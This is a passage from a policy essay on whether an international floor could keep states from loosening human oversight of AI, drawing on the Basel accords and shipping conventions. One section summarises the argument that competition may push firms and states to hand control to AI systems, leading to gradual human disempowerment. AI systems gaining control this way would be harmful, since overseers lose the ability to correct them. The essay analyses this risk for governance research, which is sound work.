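# Could an international minimum standard stop states from loosening human oversight of AI? The precedents of banking, shipping and tax

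## Why might states loosen oversight of AI, and how could a common minimum stop them?

An international minimum standard is a level of protection that states agree not to go below. Governments have negotiated such minimums for bank capital, ship safety and the taxation of multinational companies. In each field they feared that countries with strict rules would lose banks, ships or profits to countries with lax ones, and that all countries would end up with lax rules. Some scholars now raise the same worry about artificial intelligence, including the rules that keep people in charge of what AI systems do. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Whether that treaty or another instrument could serve as a minimum depends first on whether states are under pressure to loosen oversight, and on what kind of pressure.

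### Two kinds of oversight

Human oversight means that people have the authority and the means to review, correct, overrule or stop what an AI system produces or does. For example, an AI system might read a man's application for housing benefit and draft a refusal, which an official looks at before it goes out. The official provides oversight if she can see why the system proposed a refusal, has time to compare the draft with the file, and is free to send a different decision. If she has a minute per case and can only click to approve, she provides very little oversight, even though her formal role is the same.

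Institutional oversight is supervision of the system itself by auditors, review boards or public authorities. In the same benefits office, an audit body might sample last year's refusals and count how many were wrong, or a board might have to approve the system before the office could buy it. Neither would see the man's case before the decision reached him.

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, makes much the same distinction, using "human oversight" only for human judgement when an algorithm produces a particular decision. Green collected 41 policy documents that prescribe or recommend such judgement, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. Drawing on research into how people work with algorithms, Green concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask. Green proposes an institutional remedy in which an agency would have to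 justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned human check works, and could not use it until the public had reviewed and approved the justification.

A government can weaken an applicant's protection by dropping the official's check, or by keeping the check but abolishing the audit. An international minimum that required only the check would still let governments abolish the audit.

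### The pull down and the pull up

Regulatory competition occurs when states adjust their rules to attract or keep firms, capital or activity that could go elsewhere. It becomes a race to the bottom when states loosen their rules in response to each other, until all have weaker rules than they would have chosen together.

The usual example, retold in *Regulatory Competition and International Cooperation* (Genschel and Plümper, 1997), comes from American company law. Each US state grants charters to corporations and must recognise the charters of other states, so a company could choose the law it liked best. States competed for the business by offering company-friendly terms, and protection for shareholders, employees and customers fell. Delaware won the competition, which is why this pattern is called the "Delaware effect".

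The political scientist David Vogel described an opposite pressure, toward stricter rules, which he called the California effect. Californians wanted increasingly tight limits on car emissions, and their market was so large that manufacturers elsewhere had to meet the limits or stop selling there. Other governments then had a reason to raise their own standards. Domestic firms may also lobby for a strict rule if they can comply with it more easily than their foreign competitors.

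Competition between states puts more pressure on rules that companies can escape by moving. A company can choose where to get its charter, but a car sold in California must meet the state's emissions limit wherever it was built. Rules on AI oversight could be of either kind. If a state requires a person to review every refusal of credit to its residents, a lender cannot avoid the rule by moving its programmers abroad. If the state regulates how a company supervises the AI systems in its own laboratory, the company can consider moving the laboratory. A government benefits office cannot move, so competition affects it only indirectly, through budgets and the government's wish to look welcoming to AI firms.

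### A game between two states

Suppose two states each have an oversight rule, and each decides separately whether to keep or loosen it. The numbers below represent how good each outcome is overall for each government, taking into account safety, investment and tax revenue.

| | B keeps the rule | B loosens |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the rule | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A loosens | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

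If B keeps its rule, A gets 3 by keeping its own and 4 by loosening it. If B loosens, A gets 1 by keeping and 2 by loosening. Loosening is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning that it is the better choice whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both loosen and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping their rules. Game theorists call this the prisoners' dilemma. In Genschel and Plümper's model, which has many states instead of two, non-cooperation is also dominant at the start.

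If loosening carries a penalty, *p*, and B keeps its rule, A gets 4 − *p* by loosening and 3 by keeping its own. If B loosens, A gets 2 − *p* by loosening and 1 by keeping. A therefore does better by keeping its rule, whatever B does, once *p* is larger than 1. At *p* = 1.5, for instance, loosening gives A 2.5 instead of 3 if B keeps its rule, and 0.5 instead of 1 if B loosens. The same is true for B, so both states keep their rules, both get 3, and neither incurs the penalty. Promises alone would not change these payoffs, so each state would still gain by breaking its own promise, even though it would welcome the other's.

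Repeating the choice can create a penalty for loosening. Suppose two states face the same choice every year, and each will loosen for good once the other has done so. A state that loosens first gets 4 that year and 2 every year after, instead of the 3 a year it would get if both kept their rules. A government therefore does better to keep its rule if it values next year more than half as much as this one. This works only if the government expects the other state to notice and respond, and it is harder to sustain among thirty states than between two.

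A coordination problem looks similar but needs a different solution. Suppose the two states want a single form on which firms report AI failures. Each gets 3 if they use the same form and 1 if they use different forms. They may disagree over whose form to adopt, but once they have chosen one, a state that switches alone drops from 3 to 1, so publishing the agreement is enough and nobody has to police it. If AI oversight is a coordination problem, an international standard needs little more than good drafting. If it is a prisoners' dilemma, the same standard would not change what states do unless there were a penalty for breaking it.

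### Is oversight of AI under this pressure?

Officials talk as though AI rules were a matter of competition. A clear example is the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the text of an executive order that President Trump issued on 11 December 2025. Trump describes the United States as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and asks that American companies be free to innovate "without cumbersome regulation". The order targets AI laws passed by individual American states. Trump gave the Attorney General 30 days to form a task force solely to challenge such laws, and told the Commerce Department to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the department finds onerous.

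The order does not mention human oversight. Its stated complaints are about having fifty different state regimes, rules against algorithmic discrimination, and states that regulate beyond their borders. Trump also commissioned a draft federal law to override conflicting state laws, but exempted lawful state rules on a state government's own purchase and use of AI. The proposed law would therefore not override a state rule that officials must check benefit refusals.

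The order singled out a 2024 Colorado law that had not yet taken effect. In May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. His office described it as the result of work "to keep Colorado a top state for innovation and entrepreneurship" (quoted in MLex, *Colorado Gov. Polis signs legislation amending state's AI law*, 2026). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), the new act drops the old law's requirements for risk programmes and impact assessments, and its duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination.

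Under the new act, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), those who use AI in important decisions, including decisions on essential government benefits, must still offer anyone who gets an adverse outcome an explanation and an opportunity for meaningful human review. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the review applies only where it is commercially reasonable, and the privacy group EPIC objects that many industries are exempt and that individuals cannot sue. Colorado removed the paperwork an auditor or regulator would want to see about the system as a whole, which is closer to institutional oversight. It is also unclear whether rivalry with other states drove the change. EPIC describes the Colorado law as a prime target of the Trump administration, so the state may have been yielding to federal pressure rather than trying to keep firms from moving to a neighbour.

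The European Union followed in the summer by postponing its AI Act's requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include human oversight. The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The Council, which represents the member governments, gave its final approval on 29 June. In the announcement, reproduced in *Artificial Intelligence* by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the Cypriot deputy minister Marilena Raouna welcomed a step towards "a more competitive European Union".

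Late preparation is another plausible explanation. In the recitals of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council attribute the trouble to delays in technical standards and national supervisory arrangements, and they deny any reduction in the level of protection. The European Parliament's press notice on its vote, *AI Act* (2026), likewise presents the delay as a way to prevent legal uncertainty. An information site on the Act, in a page also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, counts two new prohibitions and no rollback of anything already in force. That count misses one softened duty, which affects the people who check AI systems. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now have to take measures to support that understanding. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much, dismisses the whole package in *A Frozen Clock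 and a Frozen Problem* as "more cosmetic than real". The EU's 27 states are also under one rule, so no member undercut another here, and if competition caused the loosening, it came from outside the EU.

In all three cases, officials cited competitiveness, but in their statements they did not name a firm that had left or a foreign rule they needed to match. Older cases offer firmer evidence. Genschel and Plümper report that in early 1990 Belgium cut its withholding tax on interest from 25 to 10 percent because savings were moving to Luxembourg, and gave up revenue worth 0.9 percent of GDP in the first year. In AI, there have been threats to leave. OpenAI's chief executive suggested in 2023 that the company might leave the EU if regulation proved too heavy. A threat may be enough to sway a legislature, but it is weaker evidence of a race than a government loosening its rules in response to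 firms or money leaving.

The case for expecting a race to loosen human oversight in particular rests more on argument. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that as AI systems become better and faster at decisions about investment or supply chains, a company that insists on strict human oversight will fall behind one that hands over control, and may become unable to compete. The paper applies the same reasoning to governments, since a state that relies on people for defence, economic development or regulation may lose ground to one that gives AI more power. Companies that gain from automation can also spend some of the proceeds on changing the rules.

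National law can deal with the first part of this by binding every firm in the country equally, but a common minimum would have to deal with firms abroad and rival states. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the reward for loosening grows as the systems improve rather than staying fixed at 1, so a penalty that deters today may be too small in five years. They describe this mechanism but do not measure it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technical progress in AI.

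Another objection is that the assumed payoffs are wrong. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that governments are mistaken in believing they must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, so a lead gained by deregulating does not last. Good rules can also speed up investment by reducing uncertainty. In terms of the game, the state that loosens alone gets less than 4. If it gets less than 3, no state has a reason to loosen first, and better information could deter states as a penalty would. But governments act on the payoffs they expect. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws after its supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose to China, though the measure did not become law.

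Competition may even push standards up, and the best-developed model of this comes from banking. Economists long expected states to compete by lowering the capital ratio they require, which is a bank's loss-absorbing funds divided by its assets, usually weighted by risk. Yet after the financial crisis, Switzerland required its largest banks to have a ratio of 10 percent, when the international minimum under Basel III was 7 percent. Haufler and Maier (2017) show in *Regulatory competition in capital standards with selection effects among banks* that Swiss banks' share of European bank lending still rose from under 4 percent in 2008 to 6.5 percent in 2015.

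Haufler and Maier explain how this could happen. Borrowers cannot tell a sound bank from a weak one, but when a strict rule drives out the weakest banks, borrowers learn that the remaining ones are better on average and pay more for their loans. Up to a point, this extra income outweighs the banks' extra cost of capital. Weaker banks abroad take over some of the lost lending, so part of the risk moves to foreign taxpayers. When governments care equally about bank profits, consumers and taxpayers, each sets a stricter rule than the countries would choose jointly. This finding depends on that weighting, and earlier models all produced the opposite result. Other causes, such as the troubles of rival banks after the crisis, could also explain the Swiss figures.

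Something similar could happen with AI. A hospital that has to answer for its mistakes might pay extra for a diagnostic system from a country known for strict oversight. The benefits office is less likely to do so, because the agency chooses the system but the applicant suffers the error. Buyers will push standards up in this way only if they lose when oversight fails, and many of the decisions that oversight rules protect have no such buyer.

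### What a floor has to change

A floor is an internationally agreed minimum standard that states may exceed but should not undercut. Because it sets no ceiling, the California effect can still push standards up. Where the pressure is to lower them, a floor has to take away the extra 1 that a state gets by loosening. Other states could impose a charge, tax away the gain, or apply a market access condition, which lets in foreign firms, ships or products only if they meet a given standard.

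Only states that have kept the rule will enforce a market access condition, whereas the simple game assumed that any state that loosens is penalised whatever the others do. If the penalty is 1.5 and B has kept the rule, A gets 2.5 by loosening and 3 by keeping the rule, so A keeps it. If B has loosened, its market is open to everyone, and A gets 2 by loosening and 1 by keeping the rule, so A loosens too. This is an assurance game with two stable outcomes, a good one in which both states keep the rule and a bad one in which both loosen. The hard part is getting enough states to start together. In bank regulation, as Genschel and Plümper describe it, each state that joined made staying out less attractive to the rest, until the prisoners' dilemma had become an assurance game or an even easier one.

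Whether a penalty deters also depends on how likely it is. If a state gains 1 from loosening oversight and other states detect it one time in four, the penalty must be larger than 4 to deter it. Rivals would know of a statute's repeal the same day, but a state could loosen human oversight just as much with an unpublished instruction to caseworkers to clear an AI system's drafts twice as fast.

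## How did the Basel accords set a minimum for bank capital, and has it held?

In the 1980s, bank regulators had to get countries to adopt a minimum for bank capital at the same time. A bank's capital is the money its owners have put in plus the profits they have left in, and losses reduce it before depositors lose anything. A bank with 100 million of loans, 95 million of deposits and 5 million of capital can write off 5 million of bad loans and still repay its depositors. Owners like to keep capital low because the same money then supports more lending and earns a higher return. A government that allows low capital gives its banks a price advantage over foreign ones.

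### Deadlock among the central banks

Genschel and Plümper trace the fall in bank capital to the opening of financial markets from the 1960s onwards. Once borrowers and lenders could take their business abroad, banks faced more competition and operated with less capital. The failures of Herstatt in Germany and Franklin National in the United States showed that trouble at one bank could spread across borders. In 1982 Mexico announced it could not meet its interest payments. Politicians and bankers feared that other Latin American borrowers would follow, and many of the international banks that had lent to them had very little capital to cover losses.

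Central bankers from the main industrial countries discussed the problem at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, Switzerland, and declared that supervisors should not let capital fall any further. But a country that raised its requirement alone would put its own banks at a disadvantage, so they began negotiating a common standard.

The negotiators first had to agree on what to count as capital, because each country defined it differently. In 1984 a working group found a way to compare the figures, but the comparison made agreement harder. Swiss banks had capital worth about 7 percent of their assets and French banks less than 2 percent, so a minimum high enough to matter would cost French banks a great deal and Swiss banks nothing. Germany and Switzerland maintained that their own rules were adequate and only the other countries needed to act. In early 1986 participants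 at a BIS meeting admitted that a common requirement looked unlikely.

### The deal between Washington and London

The Americans were in more of a hurry. Continental Illinois, one of the country's largest banks, had collapsed in May 1984, and Congress wanted safer rules. The American Bankers Association warned that it would oppose any attempt to raise standards in the United States alone. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, therefore needed foreign partners, though not all at once. In July 1986 it approached the Bank of England, which regulated banks in a similar way, and after six months of secret talks the two announced a joint capital standard in January 1987.

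Most of the other central banks were outraged at the secrecy, and the technical details were controversial. But those central banks could not ignore the deal, because the United States and Britain could require foreign banks to meet the same standard to keep operating in their markets. No international bank could leave London and New York and stay competitive, so the implicit threat worked before anyone imposed the requirement.

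Japan agreed next, though it had more to lose than most. Seven of the world's ten largest banks were Japanese, and they supposedly owed part of their competitive edge to low capital. But Japan was already in a serious trade dispute with the United States and did not want another over banking. It negotiated separately with the Federal Reserve and accepted the Anglo-American standard with some revisions. When the whole group reconvened in late summer 1987, the three most important financial centres had already agreed. Even Switzerland and Germany gave in, since their banks would have found the standard hard to escape anyway. The group published a draft in December 1987 and adopted the final accord in July 1988.

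Genschel and Plümper see this as stopping a downward spiral. *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998), by Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors, argues instead that American politicians used the accord to shift some of the cost of regulating their own banks onto foreign ones, above all Japanese banks. The negotiating record fits either reading, since a government that fears losing access to New York will sign whether or not it believes in the common interest. A group of states with large enough markets could therefore create a minimum that others did not want, though the reluctant members might look for ways around it.

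### What the 8 percent rule requires

The 1988 accord applied to internationally active banks and required them to have capital of at least 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992:

capital ÷ (sum of each asset × its risk weight) ≥ 8%

The accord assigns each broad type of asset a risk weight, which is the percentage of its value that counts in calculating a bank's minimum capital. The weight is 100 percent for a loan to a company and 50 percent for a home mortgage.

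| 100 million of this asset | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to companies | 100% | 100 million | 8 million |
| Home mortgages | 50% | 50 million | 4 million |
| Loans to banks in rich countries | 20% | 20 million | 1.6 million |
| Rich-country government bonds | 0% | 0 | 0 |

At least half of the capital had to be shareholders' money and retained profits. The rest could include weaker items, such as some long-term debt and up to 45 percent of the unrealised gains on shares the bank owned. Counting these gains suited Japanese banks, which had large shareholdings in other companies.

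The weights also influence which loans a bank makes. Suppose a bank has 8 million of capital and can earn 1 million a year on 100 million of company loans, or 600,000 on 100 million of mortgages. Its capital supports only 100 million of company loans but 200 million of mortgages, which would earn 1.2 million. Switching to mortgages therefore makes the bank more money, and it still reports a ratio of 8 percent. But its total lending has doubled, so losses of 4 percent of its loans, rather than 8 percent, would now wipe out its capital.

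Banks could also take more risk within a category. A loan to a large, stable company had the same weight as a loan to a struggling one, so a bank could sell the safer loan, keep the riskier one and report an unchanged ratio. Government bonds needed no capital. Greece's bonds had a weight of zero in the EU, but in 2012 private holders had to accept a cut of more than half in the bonds' face value.

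### Did banks end up with more capital?

In 1999 the Basel Committee, the group of supervisors and central bankers that looks after the accord, published a review called *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour*. It compared the capital ratios of major banks in the Group of Ten countries before and after the accord and surveyed research on how banks had responded. The average ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets rose from 9.3 percent in 1988 to 11.2 percent in 1996. But the average was already above the minimum in 1988, American law also became stricter over the period, and every country in the comparison had signed the accord, so there was no group of similar countries without it to compare them with. The Committee was also cautious about how much of the rise to attribute to the accord, and it warned that some banks had learned to exploit the crude risk weights, which was making their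 ratios less meaningful.

John Wagster's *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks* (1996) is an event study, which measures how far share prices moved when news came out, beyond what the general market would predict. Shareholders in Japanese banks made a cumulative gain of about 32 percent, although their shares should have fallen if the accord was going to take away the banks' advantage. Investors apparently did not expect the accord to hurt these banks, perhaps because of the concession on unrealised gains. Japanese markets were booming at the time, which makes the size of the effect hard to trust, and share prices reflect expected profits rather than safety.

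The concession became a problem when Japanese share prices collapsed after 1989, reducing the banks' capital. In early 1998, during a banking crisis, the Japanese government let banks value their shares at the purchase price instead of the lower market price. It also let them count as capital part of the increase in value of land they had owned for years. Japan kept the 8 percent minimum, but these changes raised the banks' reported ratios without adding to their funds. Supervisors call this forbearance, which means letting a weak bank carry on when the rules would have them intervene.

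Outside Japan, private lenders had begun to help enforce the accord. According to Genschel and Plümper, rating agencies such as Moody's adopted it as a baseline for judging banks, and undercapitalised banks then paid more to borrow from other banks, so low capital stopped being an advantage. Countries that had played no part in the negotiations, including Australia, Spain and Turkey, also adopted the standard. Genschel and Plümper concluded that the spiral had turned into a race to the top. But they wrote in 1997, before Japan's accounting changes and eleven years before the financial crisis showed that many banks with respectable ratios had too little capital.

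The Committee responded to the crisis with Basel III, whose first part it completed between 2010 and 2014. Esho (2025), in *Just get it done*, a speech as the Committee's outgoing secretary general, reported that core capital in Europe, which is mostly shareholders' money, rose from 6.5 percent of risk-weighted assets in 2011 to 13.5 percent in 2017. Banks hardly changed how they calculated risk-weighted assets over that period, so a new formula cannot explain the increase. According to the Committee's own evaluations, bank lending did not suffer noticeably, and better-capitalised banks lent more.

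That is a much larger rise than the one after 1988, but comparing ratios before and after Basel III does not show that the accord caused all of it. Investors had just lost a great deal of money and wanted safer banks. National supervisors had also begun testing whether banks could survive a severe recession, and several governments had set their own requirements above the minimum. The ratio reached 13.5 percent when Basel III required 7 percent of most banks, so the minimum was probably only one reason for the increase.

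Esho also said that in 2017 a sample of 29 large international banks estimated that the remaining reforms would raise their minimum capital by about 8 percent at the median, and a few expected 20 to 50 percent. By the end of 2024 the median estimate was roughly zero. Esho suspected that the estimate fell partly because the banks had rearranged their assets and partly because they had exaggerated the increase at first.

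### A shared mistake, captured negotiators and free rescues

Countries that adopt the same rule also adopt its errors. Jeffrey Friedman and Wladimir Kraus argued in *Engineering the Financial Crisis* (2011) that risk weights had encouraged banks to buy the securities at the centre of the 2008 crash. From 2001 American regulators gave top-rated mortgage-backed securities a weight of 20 percent. A bank with 100 million of mortgages needed 4 million of capital, but if it exchanged them for top-rated securities backed by similar mortgages, it needed only 1.6 million. The international rules later used credit ratings in a similar way. If each country had set its own weights, some might have avoided the mistake.

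How much the weights drove the buying is less certain. A 2014 study of American banks by Isil Erel, Taylor Nadauld and René Stulz found that the typical bank held trivial amounts of these securities, although some large banks held more than their core capital. All the banks had the same weights, so something else must explain why a few bought so much more than the rest. Basel III still added a leverage ratio as a safeguard. It ignores risk weights and requires capital of at least 3 percent of everything the bank owns or has lent. The 100 million of government bonds that needed no capital under the 1988 weights needs 3 million under this ratio. As Esho points out, two banks with the same leverage ratio can have very different risks, so the Committee uses the ratio alongside the risk-weighted requirement.

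A second complaint, made by Ranjit Lall in *From Failure to Failure* (2012), is that large international banks had captured the Committee, meaning that it had come to serve the industry it was meant to restrain. Their lobby group, the Institute of International Finance, got involved early in the work on Basel II, the 2004 revision, while smaller banks and other critics arrived after the main decisions had been made. Large banks won the right to calculate risk weights with their own models. A bank that estimates its own risks can save money by underestimating them, and in 2017 the Committee itself noted a "worrying degree of variability" in the results. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority included that phrase among its reasons for adopting the later reforms in *PS1/26* (2026).

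Lall expected Basel III to fail for the same reasons. The doubling of European core capital and the number of governments that chose to exceed the minimum are hard to reconcile with that prediction. Switzerland set its requirement at 10 percent, and Sweden announced a core requirement of 12 percent for its four largest banks. The United States used a stricter formula than the international one to calculate its surcharge for the biggest banks. If large banks had dictated the international minimum, they had much less success with these national governments. However, the crisis may have weakened the banks' influence only temporarily.

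In *Is the International Convergence of Capital Adequacy Regulation Desirable?* (2003), Viral Acharya argued that a common capital requirement can leave every country with the most lenient policy on failing banks. His theoretical model has two countries with the same capital requirement, one that closes failing banks and one that usually rescues them. Banks in the second country can take more risks because they expect to be rescued, and their competition reduces the profits of banks in the first. The stricter government may then have to become more lenient to keep its own banks in business. The remedy in the model is to require more capital where the government is more forgiving, which a uniform minimum does not do.

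After 2008, governments tried to close this gap by agreeing that the largest banks should also issue debt that authorities could write off if a bank failed. Credit Suisse tested the arrangement in March 2023. Its core capital ratio was about 14 percent at the end of 2022, far above the minimum, but customers still withdrew their money. The Swiss authorities arranged a takeover by UBS with state support instead of putting Credit Suisse through the planned procedure. By Acharya's logic, a minimum for AI that covered only the human check could lead states to compete by loosening the audits.

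### Peer review without penalties

No international body can fine a country for breaking the Basel rules. The Basel Committee (2026) describes its decisions as having "no legal force" and depending on its members' commitments. Governments have to write the standards into national law. The Committee checks their rules mainly through the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme, in which members volunteer for review by officials from other member countries.

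The reviewers compare the national rules with the international text, list the differences and judge how much each one matters. The Committee publishes the result. Esho hopes investors will then allow for the differences when they compare banks, so that a country with lenient rules gains little from its banks' inflated capital ratios. This depends on investors reading the reviews and caring about the findings, but a creditor who expects a government to rescue the bank has little reason to do either.

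In December 2014 the reviewers graded the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades. Among other things, they objected that the EU had exempted banks from a capital charge on derivatives contracts with many ordinary companies. Although the grade embarrassed the EU, its legislators kept the exemption when they revised the law a decade later.

The reviews also cover only the written rules, not how strictly supervisors apply them. This matters more since the Federal Reserve cut its supervisory staff by more than 30 percent, according to one of its governors, Michael Barr, in his dissent from the bank capital proposals of March 2026. A reviewer comparing American capital rules with the Basel text would not learn of the cut. Likewise, a reviewer who checked only that a state still had a law on human oversight of AI would not learn that its government had dismissed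 most of the auditors.

### The departures of 2025 and 2026

The second part of Basel III, which the Committee completed between 2017 and 2019, deals with how banks calculate risk. One of its main elements is the output floor, which limits how far a bank can lower its risk-weighted assets by using its own models. Once the rule is fully in force, a bank's total must be at least 72.5 percent of what the standard method produces. For example, if a bank's only business had risk-weighted assets of 100 million under the standard method and 60 million under the bank's own model, the bank would have to use 72.5 million.

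According to Esho, the new rules for loans and for operational failures such as fraud were in force in over 80 percent of member jurisdictions by October 2025. Most of the delay concerns the rules for trading, known as the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book. Trading typically accounts for only about 5 percent of a bank's risk-weighted assets, but it is the business that banks can most easily conduct from another country. A lender to small firms in Lyon competes mainly with other lenders under French rules, whereas a bank selling derivatives to a pension fund may compete with one in New York.

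According to the Council of the EU, the law that adopted the reforms allows the European Commission to postpone the trading rules for up to two years, and to soften them for up to three, if other countries deviate significantly. The Commission postponed them for the full two years. In June 2026 it adopted a multiplier that would offset the rules' effect on banks facing higher requirements for three years from January 2027, provided the European Parliament and the Council did not object. The Commission explained in *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* that other major jurisdictions were running late and European banks needed a level playing field.

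Britain postponed the whole package by a year, to January 2027. The Prudential Regulation Authority cites uncertainty over when other major jurisdictions would act, as well as competitiveness and growth. It delayed the rules on banks' own trading models by another year, to January 2028. *Draft SI The Capital Requirements Regulation (Market Risk Transitional Provision) Regulations 2026* (2026), a notice on the law firm blog Regulation Tomorrow, attributes the second delay to the extra complexity that moving first would create for international banks. The regulator also adjusted some of the standards, for instance to ensure that requirements for loans to small businesses and infrastructure would not rise overall.

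These statements are better evidence of regulatory competition than the official remarks about AI, because the regulators tie their decisions to what other countries have done. Much of the uncertainty concerned the United States. Barr, then the Federal Reserve's head of bank supervision, had proposed raising the biggest banks' requirements by 19 percent, and later suggested 9 percent, according to Banking Dive. Neither version became law. In March 2026 Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, proposed a much lighter package, and the Board voted 6–1 to publish it for comment, with Barr dissenting.

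The figures for the new package depend on which parts they include. *Loosening the Reins*, on the legal site Mondaq, gives a 1.4 percent increase for the part that implements Basel III. The other figures come from *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr* (Barr, 2026).

| Change to the rules | Effect on required capital at the largest US banks |
|---|---|
| Basel III proposal alone | up 1.4% |
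| Lower surcharge for the biggest banks | down 3.8% ($33 billion) |
| Both of these, plus new stress tests | down 4.8% |
| All of these, plus a looser leverage rule | down 6.0% ($60 billion) |

The first three rows measure core capital, and the last measures a slightly wider category at the eight or so biggest banks. Smaller banks would get larger percentage cuts than the 4.8 percent in the third row. Federal Reserve staff estimate 5.2 percent for the next tier of large banks and 7.8 percent for those below (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). The agencies call the overall decrease modest and point out that capital would remain well above its level before the financial crisis (OCC, *Agencies Request Comment on Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework*, 2026).

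Much of the reduction comes from requirements that the United States had set above the international minimum. The clearest case is the surcharge, whose stricter formula was an American addition, so trimming that addition does not take the country below the agreed level. The Basel III part of the proposal does depart from the agreement, even though it raises capital slightly. Barr counted more than 20 material deviations that weaken the standard. The most important is that the proposal drops the output floor and uses the standard method as a cap on the capital required for trading. In the earlier example, a bank whose model gives 60 million could use 60 million, and one whose model gives 130 million could use 100 million. Barr warned that other countries would copy this and that a "race to the bottom" could follow.

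Bowman (2026) replied in *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals* that the deviations are modest and that the Basel Committee itself accepts national adjustments. Some of the deviations follow from American law, which does not let regulators base risk weights on credit ratings. She added that the largest deviation makes the American rules stricter, because banks could no longer use their own models for loans. She has a point about loans, since without such models, banks cannot use them to understate their risks. But that does not address Barr's objection about trading, where banks could still use their own models without the floor.

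The United States has completed some of the looser rules. It relaxed the leverage rule in November 2025, and in September 2026 the Federal Reserve voted 6–1 to approve the stress test changes (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The capital proposals are not yet final. Bowman told Congress on 1 December that she expected the Board to vote on them before the end of the month (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*). The Committee's oversight body repeated its call for "full and consistent implementation" on 9 March, ten days before the American proposals came out (BIS 2026).

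Europe has so far responded as Barr feared, although the American proposals cannot have caused the EU's delays, which began earlier. *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* (Wilkes, 2026) reported in May that the Commission would begin work on lasting changes to its trading rules, to keep level with the United States. *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* (Wilkes, 2026) reported that in early December the Commission was still deciding what to include. The EU has mainly loosened its rules on trading, the business that can most easily move, while its rules on ordinary lending have been in force since January 2025.

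In 1987 the United States and Britain got others to join by hinting that they might close their markets. The EU's law contains a milder response: loosening its own rules when others do. As in the repeated game, the prospect of being matched can deter a state from loosening first, but only if its government does not want the other's rules weakened. Bowman defends the American package by arguing that the old requirements pushed lending out of the banks and held back growth, and a regulator who believes that has little reason to fear Europe doing the same.

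## How do shipping conventions bind ships registered in lax states?

A shipowner can escape a strict rule by registering the ship in another state, which takes a fee and some paperwork and need not interrupt the ship's voyage. A bank would have to move staff and customers to another country. The state that registers a ship is its flag state, and that state's law governs the ship's safety, crew and taxes wherever it sails. Some states accept only ships with owners or crews of their own nationality. Others run open registries, which accept ships from owners anywhere, and critics call their flags "flags of convenience".

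### Why registries are lenient

In the 1920s American shipowners began moving ships to Panama's registry, partly so that their liners could serve alcohol during Prohibition and partly to avoid American wages and labour laws. Liberia opened its registry in 1948, and a company in Virginia runs it today. An open registry earns fees from every ship and can attract more ships by charging little, inspecting lightly and asking few questions about ownership.

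When a neglected ship sinks or leaks, most of the damage usually happens outside the state that registered it. In March 1978 the Amoco Cadiz, a Liberian-flagged tanker owned by an American oil company, ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of crude oil. France had to clean its beaches, although Liberia had collected the registration fees. Leniency is therefore more tempting in shipping than in banking, where a government that lets its banks run down their capital may have to rescue them.

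### The conventions and the outsider clause

Governments negotiate common rules for ships at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), a United Nations agency. Its main safety convention, SOLAS, grew out of a 1914 treaty agreed after the Titanic sank. SOLAS covers hulls, fire protection, lifeboats and radios. MARPOL limits pollution from ships, and STCW sets minimum training for their crews.

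The IMO has no inspectors and cannot fine or stop a ship. Each flag state is supposed to survey its ships and certify that they meet the conventions. Many flag states leave most of this work to classification societies, private bodies that the shipowner chooses and pays. An owner could pick an undemanding flag state and surveyor and still get the full set of certificates.

An owner could also register the ship in a state that has not joined the convention. If ports applied SOLAS only to ships from member states, those ships would cost more to run, and every state that joined would risk losing business. The conventions prevent this with a clause on "no more favourable treatment". MARPOL requires member states to hold ships from non-member states to the same requirements as all other ships, and there are similar clauses for SOLAS and STCW. The non-member state never agreed to these requirements,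 but a state can set conditions for foreign ships entering its ports.

This is a market access condition that applies to the ship, so nobody has to persuade or punish the lax state that registered it. That state's flag is worth less to an owner whose ship will have to meet SOLAS in Rotterdam anyway. The United States and Britain only hinted at such a condition for foreign banks, but the shipping conventions require every member to impose it.

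### One ship's visit to Rotterdam

Under port state control, officials board visiting foreign ships to check them against the international rules. Ports had this power long before they used it much. After the Amoco Cadiz disaster, European governments began to coordinate, and in 1982 fourteen of them signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control (Paris MoU), which now has 27 members. Paris MoU (2026) describes port state control as a way to enforce the rules when the owner and the flag state have failed.

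Suppose a 32-year-old cargo ship is heading for Rotterdam under the flag of an outsider. The members of the Paris MoU share a database called THETIS, which gives each ship a risk rating. The rating depends on the ship's age, type and flag, its classification society, the company that manages it and its inspections over the past three years (Graziano, Cariou and colleagues, 2017, *Port state control inspections in the European Union*). Inspectors must board a high-risk ship once six months have passed since its last inspection in the region, a standard-risk ship after 12 months and a low-risk ship after 36. This ship is high-risk and was last inspected in the region seven months ago, so an inspector goes aboard.

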